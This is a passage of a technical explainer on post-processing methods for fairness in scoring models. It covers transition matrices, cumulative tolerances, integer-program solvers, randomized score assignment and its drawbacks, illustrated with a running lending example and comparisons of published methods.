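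Sometimes no matrix satisfies the constraints. In the running example with 2,000 borrowers, the calibrated score has a generalized false negative rate of 0.32 in group 1 and 0.57 in group 2. Giving everyone in group 1 the group's base rate as a score would raise its generalized false negative rate only to 0.50. Equalizing the generalized false positive rates fails in the same way. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalize false positives between black and white defendants. Reich and Vijaykumar found a solution for the same tool because they equalized errors at a single cutoff.

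Hsu and colleagues compared the method of Pleiss and colleagues with their own on the task of predicting poverty in East Coast states, using data from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large US census survey. The original model's AUC of 0.832 fell to 0.815 with the Pleiss method and 0.831 with the Hsu method. The largest gap in predictive rate parity in any bin rose from 0.147 to 0.415 with the Pleiss method and 0.155 with the Hsu method.

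The method did surprisingly badly on predictive rate parity, given that it was designed to preserve calibration. This may be partly because it assumes calibrated input, while this test used random forests, which Hsu and colleagues describe as uncalibrated. Their measure also uses the worst bin, so a few people in a sparse bin can determine the result. The standard deviation of the 0.415 figure was 0.154. Their own method didn't reduce the gap in predictive rate parity on the test data either, though it more than halved the gap in equalized odds.

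### What a tolerance allows

In their main comparison of solvers, Hsu and colleagues used 50 bins and, for every criterion, applied a tolerance of 0.03 to each bin separately. If the bins are equal in size, each holds about 2% of people, so a difference of 3 percentage points in the share of a group that falls in one bin is very large.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and each of the 25 lower bins holds 0.5% of group 1 and 3.5% of group 2. Each of the 25 upper bins holds 3.5% of group 1 and 0.5% of group 2. Every bin meets the tolerance, but a lender who approves the upper half of the bins accepts 87.5% of group 1 and 12.5% of group 2.

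Real scores can meet a tolerance of 0.03 for demographic parity without any remapping. Across six ACS tasks in western states, the average worst-bin gap before remapping ranged from 0.017 to 0.060. It was below 0.03 in three tasks and equal to 0.03 in a fourth. (Those experiments used a tolerance of half the original gap, which does force a change.) The same 0.03 is demanding for predictive rate parity, where the original gaps ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, so a developer should set the tolerance separately for each criterion.

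The remedy is to constrain cumulative shares. For every cutoff c, the developer requires

| Σ_{b′ ≥ c} (group 1's share of b′ − group 2's share of b′) | ≤ ε

using the new shares after the remap. This caps the gap in acceptance rates at ε wherever a lender sets the cutoff. The constraint is still linear, because it only adds up expressions that were linear already, and 50 bins need just 49 such constraints. For equalized odds, the developer writes one set for people with positive outcomes and another for people with negative outcomes.

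A per-bin tolerance could give the same guarantee only if it were far smaller. With 50 bins, a gap of ε in each can produce a gap of up to 25ε in acceptance rates. Keeping acceptance rates within 3 points would therefore require a per-bin tolerance of 0.0012, which is probably too small to verify given sampling error.

A modest cumulative tolerance can save many moves. In the running example, the groups' acceptance rates differ by 17 points at the strict cutoff and 3 points at the lenient one. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender needs 120 moves instead of 200.

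Nandy and colleagues use ratios in their version, requiring the groups' shares at or below any score to agree within a factor of exp(ε), which again gives linear constraints. For decisions that select people with the highest scores, the developer should compare the shares above each score instead. In Morgan and Pass's weapons-search example, the shares below the cutoff would be 99% and 100%, a ratio close to 1, even though the shares above it would be 1% and 0%.

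Two papers offer other ways to limit the gap. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) fixes the cumulative share of each group at a few chosen thresholds, which is enough if decisions use only those thresholds. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) limits the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions. In its simplest form, this distance is the average gap that Jiang and colleagues use, so the limit can still allow a large gap over a narrow range of thresholds.

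### Which criterion suits which use

In hiring, the legal counterpart of demographic parity is the American four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that a selection rate below 80% of the most-favored group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is also a linear constraint. If the lender in the running example were an employer hiring from the high bin, the selection rate would be 35% for group 1 and 18% for group 2, and 100 people in group 2 would have to move up to meet the rule. Demographic parity also requires no record of outcomes, which helps when an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

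Equal opportunity fits cases where the main harm is overlooking someone who qualifies. Pleiss and colleagues give the example of recruiters whose model underestimates women's salaries, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe a woman who would like to see football advertisements but is never shown any. When the positive outcome is a new offence, the people who need protection are those who would not reoffend, so the developer should apply the condition to negative outcomes instead.

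Equalized odds makes more sense when both errors are harmful. A false alarm about heart disease leads to unnecessary treatment, and a missed case delays needed treatment. If doctors can agree on how much worse one error is, equalizing a weighted sum of the two error rates across groups is a looser alternative. Pleiss and colleagues counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, and their method then needed to change very little. However, the groups could still have different kinds of error.

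Calibration and predictive rate parity matter most when a person reads the score. After the equalized odds remap in the running example, a middle score means different things in the two groups. A loan officer who noticed this could undo the correction by treating applicants with that score differently depending on their group. Equalized odds is therefore safer in an automated system that acts on the score without using the group.

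Imposing predictive rate parity on decisions can also reduce accuracy very little. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) adjusted decisions about who earns a high income so that they had equal predictive value for men and women, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. Reich and Vijaykumar's combination is the natural choice for a tool that shows a judge both a probability and a high-risk label, provided the cutoff for the label stays where the developer assumed.

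## Choosing the bins and solving for the matrix

Both groups need the same bins, because the constraints compare the groups bin by bin. A developer can make the bins equally wide or put equal numbers of people in them. Nandy and colleagues convert raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and cut it into 100 equal intervals. Hsu and colleagues suggest quantiles, so that each of 50 bins holds about 2% of people.

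Equal-count bins are narrower where scores are more common. If most of a lender's applicants score between 0.8 and 0.9, ten equal-width bins would put most of the applicants in one bin, while ten equal-count bins would spread them over several. But equal-count bins are wide where scores are rare, so applicants with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 might share one. With either kind, a lender that already knows its cutoff should put a bin boundary there.

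If the bins are quantiles of the whole population, a bin may have no members from one group. That group then has no rate of positive outcomes in the bin, so predictive rate parity is undefined. Hsu and colleagues dropped one American Community Survey task, predicting employment, because it sometimes produced such bins. A developer can instead merge such a bin with a neighboring one.

### How many bins

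More bins allow finer adjustments but leave fewer records in each bin. The number of unknown probabilities also grows with the square of the number of bins. With two groups, there are 5,000 unknowns for 50 bins and 20,000 for 100 bins.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for choosing the number of intervals in a related method, which also uses equal-width intervals but matches quantiles instead of solving for a matrix. The number grows roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data allows about twice as many intervals. The rule also caps the number so that each group typically has at least 10 records in each interval.

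For equalized odds, the developer should apply such a minimum to repayers and defaulters separately. In the running example with 2,000 borrowers, the smallest count is 20, for repayers in group 2's low bin. Splitting that bin into three would leave about seven repayers in each.

Hsu and colleagues tested different numbers of bins on predicting income across all US states, with over 500,000 people in each of the training and test sets. To make the results comparable, they sorted the new scores into 100 bins each time and measured the largest gap between groups in any bin.

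| Bins used to solve | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive rate parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8712 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.145 |
| 30 | 0.8733 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.170 |
| 40 | 0.8740 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.130 |
| 50 | 0.8743 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.146 |
| 60 | 0.8743 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.150 |

The AUC barely changes above 40 bins, and even going from 25 to 50 adds only 0.003. The fairness gaps show no clear trend. Hsu and colleagues think 40 bins did best overall, but they used a single split of the data, so another number might do best on a different split.

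The low AUC at 25 bins may also be partly due to the tolerance, which Hsu and colleagues kept the same per bin throughout. A fixed tolerance is stricter when each bin holds 4% of people than when it holds 1.7%. They recommend choosing the number of bins by how finely the user needs to distinguish people, or by cross-validation. For a dataset of a few thousand people, the minimum count per bin will usually limit the number of bins before either criterion does.

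### What to minimize

The usual objective for choosing among the matrices that meet the constraints is the movement cost:

Σ_g Σ_b Σ_b′ n_g(b) × |s(b) − s(b′)| × T_g(b, b′)

Here s(b) is the midpoint score of bin b. The counts and distances are known, so the cost is linear in the matrix entries. If the fairness constraints are also linear, the problem is a linear program.

One weakness of least movement is that it depends on the number of people moved, so it tends to put the burden on the smaller group. If group 1 in the running example were ten times larger, moving only members of group 2 would achieve demographic parity with the least movement. Dividing each group's movement by the group's size removes this effect.

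Movement cost also doesn't account for who benefits from a move. The two 200-move solutions for demographic parity have the same movement cost, though one leads to 525 wrong decisions and the other to 561. A lender that knows its cutoff can instead minimize the cost of wrong decisions, which is also linear. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) assigns people a payoff for each decision, requires the average payoff to be equal across groups, and maximizes accuracy. The problem is still a linear program whatever payoffs the developer chooses.

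A developer who wants the best ranking can maximize the AUC. Nandy and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the share of negatives in each bin by the share of positives in that bin or a higher one, then adding up the products. Both shares depend on the matrix, so the objective is quadratic. Hsu and colleagues found it harder to reach good solutions when maximizing AUC than with least movement.

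Nandy and colleagues' printed formula also needs a correction, because it counts ties as wins. Putting everyone in one bin would satisfy equalized odds and give a perfect AUC of 1. Counting each tie as half a win gives this useless solution its correct AUC of 0.5.

In the running example, both objectives give the same solution for equalized odds. The remap with 140 one-bin moves gives both groups an AUC of 0.79, which was group 2's original AUC. No remap can raise group 2's AUC, and equalized odds requires both groups to have the same ROC curve.

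### Why 140 moves is the minimum

The proof compares how well the outer bins separate repayers from defaulters in each group. In group 2, 48% of defaulters and 8% of repayers start in the low bin, a difference of 40 percentage points. No remap can increase this difference. Moving people out of the low bin shrinks it, and so does moving people in from the high bin, which holds a larger share of repayers than of defaulters. Moving people in from the middle bin leaves it unchanged, because that bin holds 44% of repayers and 44% of defaulters.

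Equalized odds therefore limits the difference in group 1's low bin to 40 points as well. That bin starts with 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, a difference of 50 points. Group 1's middle bin holds 30% of each, so moving its members into the low bin would not change the difference either. At most 40/50, or 80%, of group 1's low bin can stay, so at least 70 of its 350 members must move to another bin.

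The pattern is reversed in the high bin, where repayers lead defaulters by 50 points in group 1 and 40 in group 2. Another 70 of 350 people therefore have to leave, which brings the minimum to 140 moves.

A jump across two bins cannot lower the total. Sending someone in group 1 from the high bin to the low bin reduces the difference in the low bin, which allows one more person to stay there. This saves one move, but the jump counts as two moves instead of one. The same holds for jumps from low to high.

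Only one solution uses 140 moves. The proof shows that group 1 alone needs 140 moves, so group 2 must stay unchanged, and only one matrix for group 1 then works. Software for linear programs proves that a solution is optimal in a similar way, by calculating a lower bound that the solution exactly reaches.

### Optional limits on the matrix

Hsu and colleagues add three limits unrelated to fairness between groups. The first is on how far a person can move. In their experiments with 50 bins, the maximum is 12 bins. The developer sets the matrix entries for longer moves to zero.

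Another constraint requires a minimum share of the people in each bin to stay there, which they set at one half. This limits how many people a random draw can affect. It also prevents any new bin from becoming empty, which would make the denominator of its outcome rate zero. In the running example, the 140-move solution keeps exactly 80% of the people in group 1's outer bins in place, so it is allowed for any minimum up to 80%.

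Finally, within each group, the rate of positive outcomes must not fall from one bin to the next higher one. Without this condition, a higher score could mean a lower chance of repayment. The condition applies only to bin averages, so the remap can still reverse the order of two people. It can also force moves that don't improve fairness. If a noisy model gives one bin a lower repayment rate than the bin below it, the remap has to mix people between bins until the rates are in order.

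The first two limits are linear. The third compares ratios, as predictive rate parity does, so adding it means that even a simple equalized odds problem can no longer be solved with a linear program. A good first step is to solve the problem without the third limit and check whether the solution satisfies it anyway. In the running example it does, because repayment rates still rise from bin to bin in both groups after the remap.

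### Solving for predictive rate parity

With 50 bins, clearing the fractions in the predictive rate parity constraints produces 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 products of unknowns. Hsu and colleagues first reduce this number by introducing two new unknowns for each group and new bin, its size v and its rate of positive outcomes t:

v(b′) = Σ_b n(b) T(b, b′)

t(b′) × v(b′) = Σ_b n⁺(b) T(b, b′)

Predictive rate parity then only requires the two groups' values of t to differ by at most ε, and the condition on rising outcome rates requires t not to fall from one bin to the next. Both conditions are linear, so the only products left are t × v, one for each group and bin, or 100 in total.

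Hsu and colleagues next find the lowest and highest values that each t and v can take, dropping the conditions that involve products and keeping all the linear ones. Finding the range of v takes two linear programs. The rate t is a ratio, but the standard Charnes–Cooper transformation makes it linear by dividing every unknown by the size of the bin and fixing the rescaled size at 1. If any of these smaller problems has no solution, neither does the full problem.

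Suppose the lender in the running example keeps at least 80% of each bin in place and moves the rest by at most one bin. Group 1's new low bin can then have between 280 and 410 members, of whom between 14.3% and 20.6% repaid. If the lender also requires equalized odds, the bin can have at most 340 members.

Each t and v is then written with a fixed number of binary digits, which rounds it to one of a set of evenly spaced values in its range. A narrower range makes the rounding more precise. Four digits give 16 values, which would be about 6 percentage points apart if the repayment rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, but are only 0.4 points apart over the range from 14.3% to 20.6%. Hsu and colleagues used a precision of 0.00001, which takes 17 digits.

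With both numbers in binary, t × v breaks up into products of single digits. The product w of two digits z₁ and z₂ is 1 only if both are 1, and three linear conditions express this exactly:

w ≤ z₁, w ≤ z₂, w ≥ z₁ + z₂ − 1

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver fixes some digits, lets the others take fractional values, and solves the linear program. If even this relaxed version has a worse objective value than the best complete solution so far, the solver discards every combination that starts with those digits.

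The relaxed problems also give a lower bound on the movement cost. The optimality gap is the difference between the movement cost of the best solution found and this bound, as a percentage of that solution's cost. If the solver stops early with a gap of 10%, the true minimum is at most 10% lower than the cost of the best solution found.

### How the solvers performed

Hsu and colleagues compared this integer program with IPOPT, a local solver that works on the original products and improves a solution step by step. They used eight datasets: six ACS tasks, a heart disease dataset and COMPAS. They ran 10 trials on each, with 50 bins, a tolerance of 0.03 for every criterion and a limit of 10 minutes on a laptop. Both solvers used scores from a random forest.

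| Dataset | Optimality gap, local solver | Optimality gap, integer program | AUC, local solver | AUC, integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 62.9% | 17.1% | 0.514 | 0.738 |
| ACS public coverage | 79.7% | 7.9% | 0.542 | 0.815 |
| Heart disease | 26.4% | 3.8% | 0.830 | 0.863 |
| ACS income | 15.1% | 10.6% | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| ACS mobility | 5.4% | 2.2% | 0.797 | 0.797 |

The three ACS tasks not shown resemble the mobility task, with gaps below 4% for both solvers and almost identical AUCs. The integer program did consistently better. On seven of the eight datasets, the p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with 10 trials, so the integer program must have won every trial on those seven.

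On COMPAS and public coverage, the local solver often failed to converge within 10 minutes. The failed runs met the tolerances for demographic parity and equalized odds but heavily violated predictive rate parity. Hsu and colleagues suspect that large initial gaps in predictive rate parity caused numerical problems. The AUC of 0.514 therefore mostly reflects unfinished runs, and a developer should check that the solver converged before using its matrix. The integer program did not finish on COMPAS either, and the true minimum could have been up to 17% lower than the objective value it reached.

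The local solver is still useful for exploration. To map the trade-offs between the three criteria, Hsu and colleagues tried seven tolerances for each, or 343 combinations. They used IPOPT because the integer program was too slow. At 10 minutes per combination, the integer program would take more than two days.

They ran the integer program with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and warn that free alternatives such as HiGHS may do worse in the same time. Gurobi can also handle the products directly, by dividing the range of values into smaller and smaller regions. In their tests this worked well and sometimes beat both other methods, so it is worth trying before building the binary version if the developer has a license.

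None of this is needed for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds alone. Nandy and colleagues solved for equalized odds with 100 bins and 5 million training records in 100 seconds on a dual-core laptop. The number of records hardly affects the solver, because its input is only the counts in each bin.

### Choosing error rates first

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) avoid the integer program for yes-or-no decisions. They first choose a target true positive rate and false positive rate for each group, within the region under its ROC curve, and then look for a decision rule that achieves those rates. With two groups, the first step has only four main unknowns, however many distinct scores the model produces.

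Demographic parity and equalized odds are linear in these rates, but predictive parity, which here means equal rates of positive outcomes among the people accepted, is not. Jiang and Dobriban therefore choose a central value q and require each group's rate to differ from q by at most half the tolerance. This constraint is linear for each fixed q. They try 1,000 values of q, solve a small linear program for each and keep the best result. They prove that any loss from this search comes only from the spacing between the values of q.

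In the running example, a tolerance of 0.05 and q = 0.65 mean that between 62.5% and 67.5% of accepted borrowers must repay. Group 1's true positive rate must then be between 1.7 and 2.1 times its false positive rate. Group 2 has a lower base rate, so it needs a ratio between 5 and 6.2. Its score allows ratios up to 6, so this q is possible. With q = 0.75, group 2 would need a ratio of at least 7.9, so the search would try another value of q.

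If no q works, the method loosens all the tolerances by the smallest common factor that allows a solution. To reach the chosen rates, it mixes two neighboring cutoffs in each group and, where necessary, randomly changes as few decisions as possible.

Jiang and Dobriban compared their method with Hsu and colleagues' on two datasets. The groups were defined by race in COMPAS and by sex in ACSIncome, which is used to predict who earns over $50,000. They set a tolerance of 0.05 for all four gaps in the table and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

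| Data and method | Accuracy | Acceptance rate gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, original model | 68% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, Jiang and Dobriban | 61% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, Hsu and colleagues | 63% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| ACSIncome, original model | 79% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
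| ACSIncome, Jiang and Dobriban | 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| ACSIncome, Hsu and colleagues | 74% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Jiang and Dobriban's own method worked as intended, but their figures for Hsu and colleagues' method are much less reliable. They ran it with two bins per group, although it was designed for many. They also report that the solver sometimes returned matrices whose rows did not sum to 1, so they rescaled the rows. A rescaled matrix may not satisfy the fairness constraints. The misprinted constraint in Hsu and colleagues' paper would produce such rows if the code followed it.

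Another detail suggests that the setup was faulty. Jiang and Dobriban describe the boundary between the two bins as each group's median score. Half of each group would then be accepted before any remapping, so the gap in acceptance rates would start close to zero. A final gap of 0.26 on COMPAS is hard to explain for a method meant to keep it below 0.05. The comparison therefore shows little about how a transition matrix with 50 bins would perform.

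They report changing about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 2% on ACSIncome, but this counts only the random changes made after the cutoffs have moved. Accuracy fell by 7 and 4 percentage points, which would be impossible if so few of the original decisions had changed.

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from adding predictive parity. A method that imposed only demographic parity kept accuracy at 67% on COMPAS and 78% on ACSIncome. Its gaps in true and false positive rates were also below 0.05, but its predictive parity gap was about 0.15 on both datasets. With five racial groups on ACSIncome, meeting all four tolerances reduced accuracy from 79% to 69%. Jiang and Dobriban got the same 69% when they chose the target rates using the test data, so a better search would not have helped.

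The slowest runs, on a dataset of 1.6 million people, took about an hour. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* avoids the search over q when the only goal is to equalize across groups both the rate of positive outcomes among accepted people and the rate among refused people. It works directly with those two rates and finds the exact optimum if the scores are calibrated in each group and the groups' possible rates overlap.

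Both methods produce decisions for one particular use. If the lender later changes its cutoff, it has to solve the problem again.

### Bringing whole ROC curves together

In *FROC*, Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2025) aim for fairness at every cutoff without solving an optimization problem. At each cutoff, they require the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates to be at most ε. With ε = 0, this is equalized odds for the whole score.

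The method keeps the lower group's ROC curve unchanged and moves the upper group's curve towards it. Around each point on the lower curve, it draws a diamond containing all points within the tolerance. If the upper curve crosses the edge of the diamond, the upper group's new point is one of the crossings. Otherwise, the new point is the top or left corner of the diamond, whichever keeps more area under the curve. To reach the new point, the method randomizes among the original decision, accepting everyone, and refusing everyone.

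In the running example, group 1 is at (0.1, 0.6) and group 2 is at (0.08, 0.48) at the strict cutoff, so the total gap is 0.14. With ε = 0.05, group 1 moves to about (0.087, 0.523), so the lender keeps 87% of group 1's approvals instead of the 80% needed for exact equality. At the lenient cutoff, the lender accepts 13% of group 1's low bin instead of 20%. The transition matrix for these changes requires 90 one-bin moves instead of 140.

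The running time grows in proportion to the number of cutoffs. Vummintala and colleagues prove that the method loses as little AUC as possible if the curves consist of straight segments, the groups' points at successive cutoffs are in a similar order, and the upper curve crosses each diamond at most twice. Without these conditions, the result still meets the tolerance but may lose more AUC than necessary.

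They tested it on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, with men and women as the groups. The largest gap between the ROC curves of a logistic regression was 0.08, and reducing it to 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. This is a mild test, since the gap was already small. Across all their experiments, accuracy fell by at most 2%.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that one group's curve is above the other's. In the models Vummintala and colleagues examined, the curves crossed only where the false positive rate was below 0.2 or the true positive rate was above 0.5. They argue that practitioners rarely work in those ranges, but lenders often do, and both cutoffs in the running example fall there. The first loan example, with 400 borrowers, violates the assumption because its curves cross. A linear program for the transition matrices handles that example without any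 change.

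## Giving each person a new score

A transition matrix gives probabilities, but a lender needs one score for each applicant. Hsu and colleagues describe three ways to get one. The lender can draw a new bin at random, draw a bin but keep the applicant's relative place inside it, or average the applicant's possible new scores, though averaging can undo the correction entirely.

In the running example with 2,000 borrowers, suppose the low bin covers scores from 0 to 0.4, the middle bin 0.4 to 0.6 and the high bin 0.6 to 1, so the midpoints are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. As before, group 1's matrix moves 20% of its low bin and 20% of its high bin to the middle, and group 2's matrix changes nothing.

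### Drawing a bin and a point inside it

In Nandy and colleagues' method, the lender randomly draws a new bin for each person, then a score within that bin. Their theorem guarantees equalized odds at every cutoff only if the lender draws that score in the right way.

The repayers above a cutoff are those in higher bins and those in the cutoff's own bin who land above it. The matrix makes the number in each bin proportionate across groups, but it doesn't determine where people land within a bin. The two groups match within a bin only if the lender draws everyone's new score from the same distribution, whatever their group, outcome or old score. The paper's main text allows "an arbitrary distribution" at this step, but the proof in its appendix assumes a single distribution per bin for everyone.

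If the lender spreads people's scores evenly across each new bin and sets a cutoff of 0.9, it accepts a quarter of the high bin. That is 12% of repayers and 2% of defaulters in each group.

People who stay in their bin also need a newly drawn score, including everyone in group 2. An applicant with a score of 0.95 could end up with 0.62 without leaving the high bin, so the draw destroys the ranking within each bin. The lender can avoid this noise by giving everyone in a bin the bin's midpoint as their score. The theorem still holds, but the score then takes only three values.

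The last step of the printed algorithm mistakenly draws the point from the old bin instead of the new one, which would leave everyone in their original bin.

### Keeping a person's place in the bin

Hsu and colleagues recommend a less random version. The lender still draws the new bin, but places the applicant as far up it as they were in the old one:

new score = l′ + (s − l) / (u − l) × (u′ − l′)

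Here, s is the old score, l and u are the limits of the old bin, and l′ and u′ are the limits of the new one. An applicant with a score of 0.9 is three quarters of the way up the high bin. If the draw moves them to the middle bin, they get 0.55. Two people who make the same move stay in the same order, and people who don't change bins keep their scores.

This version guarantees equalized odds only at the boundaries between bins. Suppose 70% of the repayers in group 1's high bin score above 0.8, compared with 50% of those in group 2's. After the remap, a cutoff of 0.6 accepts 48% of repayers in each group. A cutoff of 0.8 accepts 34% in group 1 and 24% in group 2.

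The gap inside a bin can't exceed the share of repayers (or of defaulters) that the bin holds. With 50 equal-count bins, each bin has about 2% of all people. If a quarter of people repay, a bin could hold up to 8% of repayers, so the gap could still be noticeable. If a lender knows its cutoff, it can put a bin boundary there and keep the order within bins. Otherwise, it should use narrow bins or draw the point at random.

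### Averaging the possible scores

To avoid a lottery, the lender could give each applicant the average of their possible new scores, weighted by the probabilities in their row. Hsu and colleagues offer this as a "more deterministic" option. With the bin midpoints as scores, group 1's averages are:

- low: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26
- middle: 0.5
- high: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

Group 2 keeps 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows the share of repayers who pass at three cutoffs.

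| Cutoff | Group 1, random bins | Group 1, averaged scores | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 0% | 48% |

At a cutoff of 0.7, the original gap of 60% versus 48% returns. At 0.75, nobody in group 1 gets a loan. Averaging only changes the score attached to each bin. Everyone who started in group 1's high bin still shares a score, so group 1 keeps its original ROC curve, which differs from group 2's.

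After averaging, repayers have an average score of 0.62 in both groups, and defaulters have an average of 0.38. Before the remap, group 1's averages were 0.65 and 0.35. Equal averages are enough if the score sets an amount, such as a credit limit proportional to the score, because repayers in both groups then get the same limit on average. They are not enough if anyone will compare the score with a cutoff.

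Hsu and colleagues also report tests with "expected assignment", in which they multiplied the test data's bin counts by the matrix to get the average result of many random draws. In one task, predicting travel times to work in western states, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.040 to 0.027 and the AUC barely changed. Expected assignment doesn't average each person's score, so such results support random draws but aren't evidence about averaged scores.

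Mixing old and new scores carries a similar risk. Nandy and colleagues suggest giving each person α times the new score plus (1 − α) times the old one, and in their simulations the unfairness shrank steadily as α rose. But the gap may not shrink evenly across cutoffs. With α = 0.5 in the running example, someone who drops from the high bin to the middle bin gets 0.65. A cutoff of 0.7 then accepts 48% of repayers in each group, while a cutoff of 0.6 leaves the full original gap.

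### The objection to random draws

Under random assignment, two applicants from the same group with the same score can get different decisions. If the lender approves only the high bin, any two people who start in group 1's high bin have a 32% chance of getting different decisions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The lender can't tell the refused applicant what they did worse than the approved one, because the choice between them was random.

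Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that the same person can also get different results on different days. They add that a random classifier is easy to attack by repetition, because even one that is right 99% of the time on every case will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts.

Honest applicants can defeat the correction in the same way. Someone in group 1's high bin has an 80% chance of approval on the first try and a 96% chance of at least one approval in two tries. If everyone who was refused applied again, group 1's true positive rate would rise from 48% to 57.6%, close to the original 60%. Group 2's rate would stay at 48%, because its members' scores are not randomized.

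*Attainability and Optimality* also warns that users may turn random predictions back into fixed ones, which are generally unfair. A loan officer who dislikes lotteries might approve everyone whose chance of approval is above 50%. In the running example, that restores the original decisions.

There are still reasons to accept a lottery. A hard cutoff is also arbitrary, since it separates nearly identical applicants with scores of 0.599 and 0.601. Randomness can also help when people game the rules. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that a randomized rule announced in advance can be more accurate than any fixed rule. For example, when applicants can switch freely between two profiles, a random rule can distinguish the profiles but no fixed rule can. This argument only concerns accuracy, though, so it won't satisfy someone who lost the draw.

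### Unequal individual odds

In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) examine the rule for yes-or-no decisions that gives everyone between a group's two cutoffs the same fixed chance of approval. They object more to how this lottery sets the odds than to the lottery itself.

The example uses the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues analyzed, on a scale from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Black applicants never have a 50% chance. Those between their group's cutoffs have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has.

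This last point leads to a criterion called equalized individual odds, which requires that any chance of approval available to one group at some score also be available to every other group at some score. The running example fails this criterion because applicants in group 1 have either a 0% or an 80% chance of a high score, while those in group 2 have either a 0% or a 100% chance.

Their remedy replaces the fixed chance with a curve that rises from 0 at the lower cutoff to 1 at the upper one. The simplest curve is two straight lines that meet at height p, where p is the old fixed chance. They meet a fraction 1 − p of the way from the lower cutoff to the upper one. For cutoffs of 0.6 and 1 and p = 0.8, the chance rises steeply from 0 at 0.6 to 80% at 0.68, then slowly to 100% at 1. The paper's printed formula for the lower line has r − 1 where it should have r, and so gives negative probabilities.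 Higher scorers now do better within the random zone, which changes the error rates, so the developer has to choose the cutoffs and p again for each type of curve.

On the credit data, the change moved accuracy by at most 0.016 percentage points in any of the three groups reported, and the gaps in equalized odds stayed below 0.02 percentage points. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25, depending on the curve.

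Even with this remedy, the decisions are still random, so two people with the same score can get different results. The curves are continuous but can be very steep. One curve for black applicants raises the chance of approval by up to 42 percentage points for a single point of credit score. Hispanic applicants keep a single hard cutoff at 30 because their ROC curve is the lowest at the chosen point. Their chance of approval is always either 0% or 100%, so the solution fails the paper's own criterion when all four groups are compared.

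The criterion also does not require that people with equal scores have the same chance. A group could meet it even if its members needed far higher scores than people in other groups to get the same chance.

A developer with many narrow bins can limit how much the chance that a score will move by a given number of bins differs between neighboring bins. This limit is a linear constraint, so it can be added to the existing optimization.

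### Storing one draw per person

The simplest way to keep people from gaining by applying repeatedly is to draw only once per person. The lender gives each person a random number u between 0 and 1 and keeps it on file. It then adds up the probabilities in the person's row, starting from the lowest bin, and assigns the first bin at which the total exceeds u. In group 1's high bin, people with u below 0.2 go to the middle bin and everyone else stays.

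The lender can reuse u if the person's original score changes. In the running example, a person who moves to a higher old bin with the same u never gets a lower new bin, so improving their finances can't hurt them. This holds whenever each old bin's row gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given new bin or higher as the row for the next lower old bin.

The lender can compute u by hashing instead of storing it. Hashing turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The input should be a stable customer identifier combined with a secret key. If the lender hashes the application instead, an applicant can get a new draw by changing a detail.

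Wu and colleagues study an earlier method that hashes each person's features to get a separate threshold. They prove that it keeps the overall approval rate close to its target but can treat similar people almost as differently as coin flips would. Using a single random threshold for everyone treats similar people as alike as possible, but makes the overall rate much less predictable.

That unpredictability rules out using a single threshold here. Suppose the lender draws one u for the whole of group 1. Everyone in the high bin stays with probability 0.8, or everyone moves down with probability 0.2. The true positive rate is therefore either 60% or 0%, not the 48% that equalized odds requires. If the lender draws a separate u for each person, about 240 of the 300 repayers in that bin stay, with a typical deviation of 7. Wu and colleagues' own method is a compromise in which people with similar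 features are likely to share a threshold. It needs an agreed measure of how similar two people are.

A stored draw has its own drawback, because it makes bad luck permanent. Someone with u = 0.05 loses out every time they apply from group 1's high bin. Renewing the numbers every year, or using a separate one for each product, spreads the bad luck but gives people more chances to redraw.

Hsu and colleagues' limits on how far and how often people move also reduce the harm. Nandy and colleagues tested a LinkedIn system that remapped scores for only the top 100 candidates for each recommendation list, to avoid adding noise further down.

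### When a fixed rule is enough

If scores are finely graded, the lender can achieve demographic parity without a lottery, because parity depends only on how many people are in each bin. In the running example, the lender can raise group 2 by moving up the 30 highest scorers in the low bin and the 170 highest scorers in the middle bin. This keeps everyone in group 2 in order and will usually be more accurate than choosing people at random.

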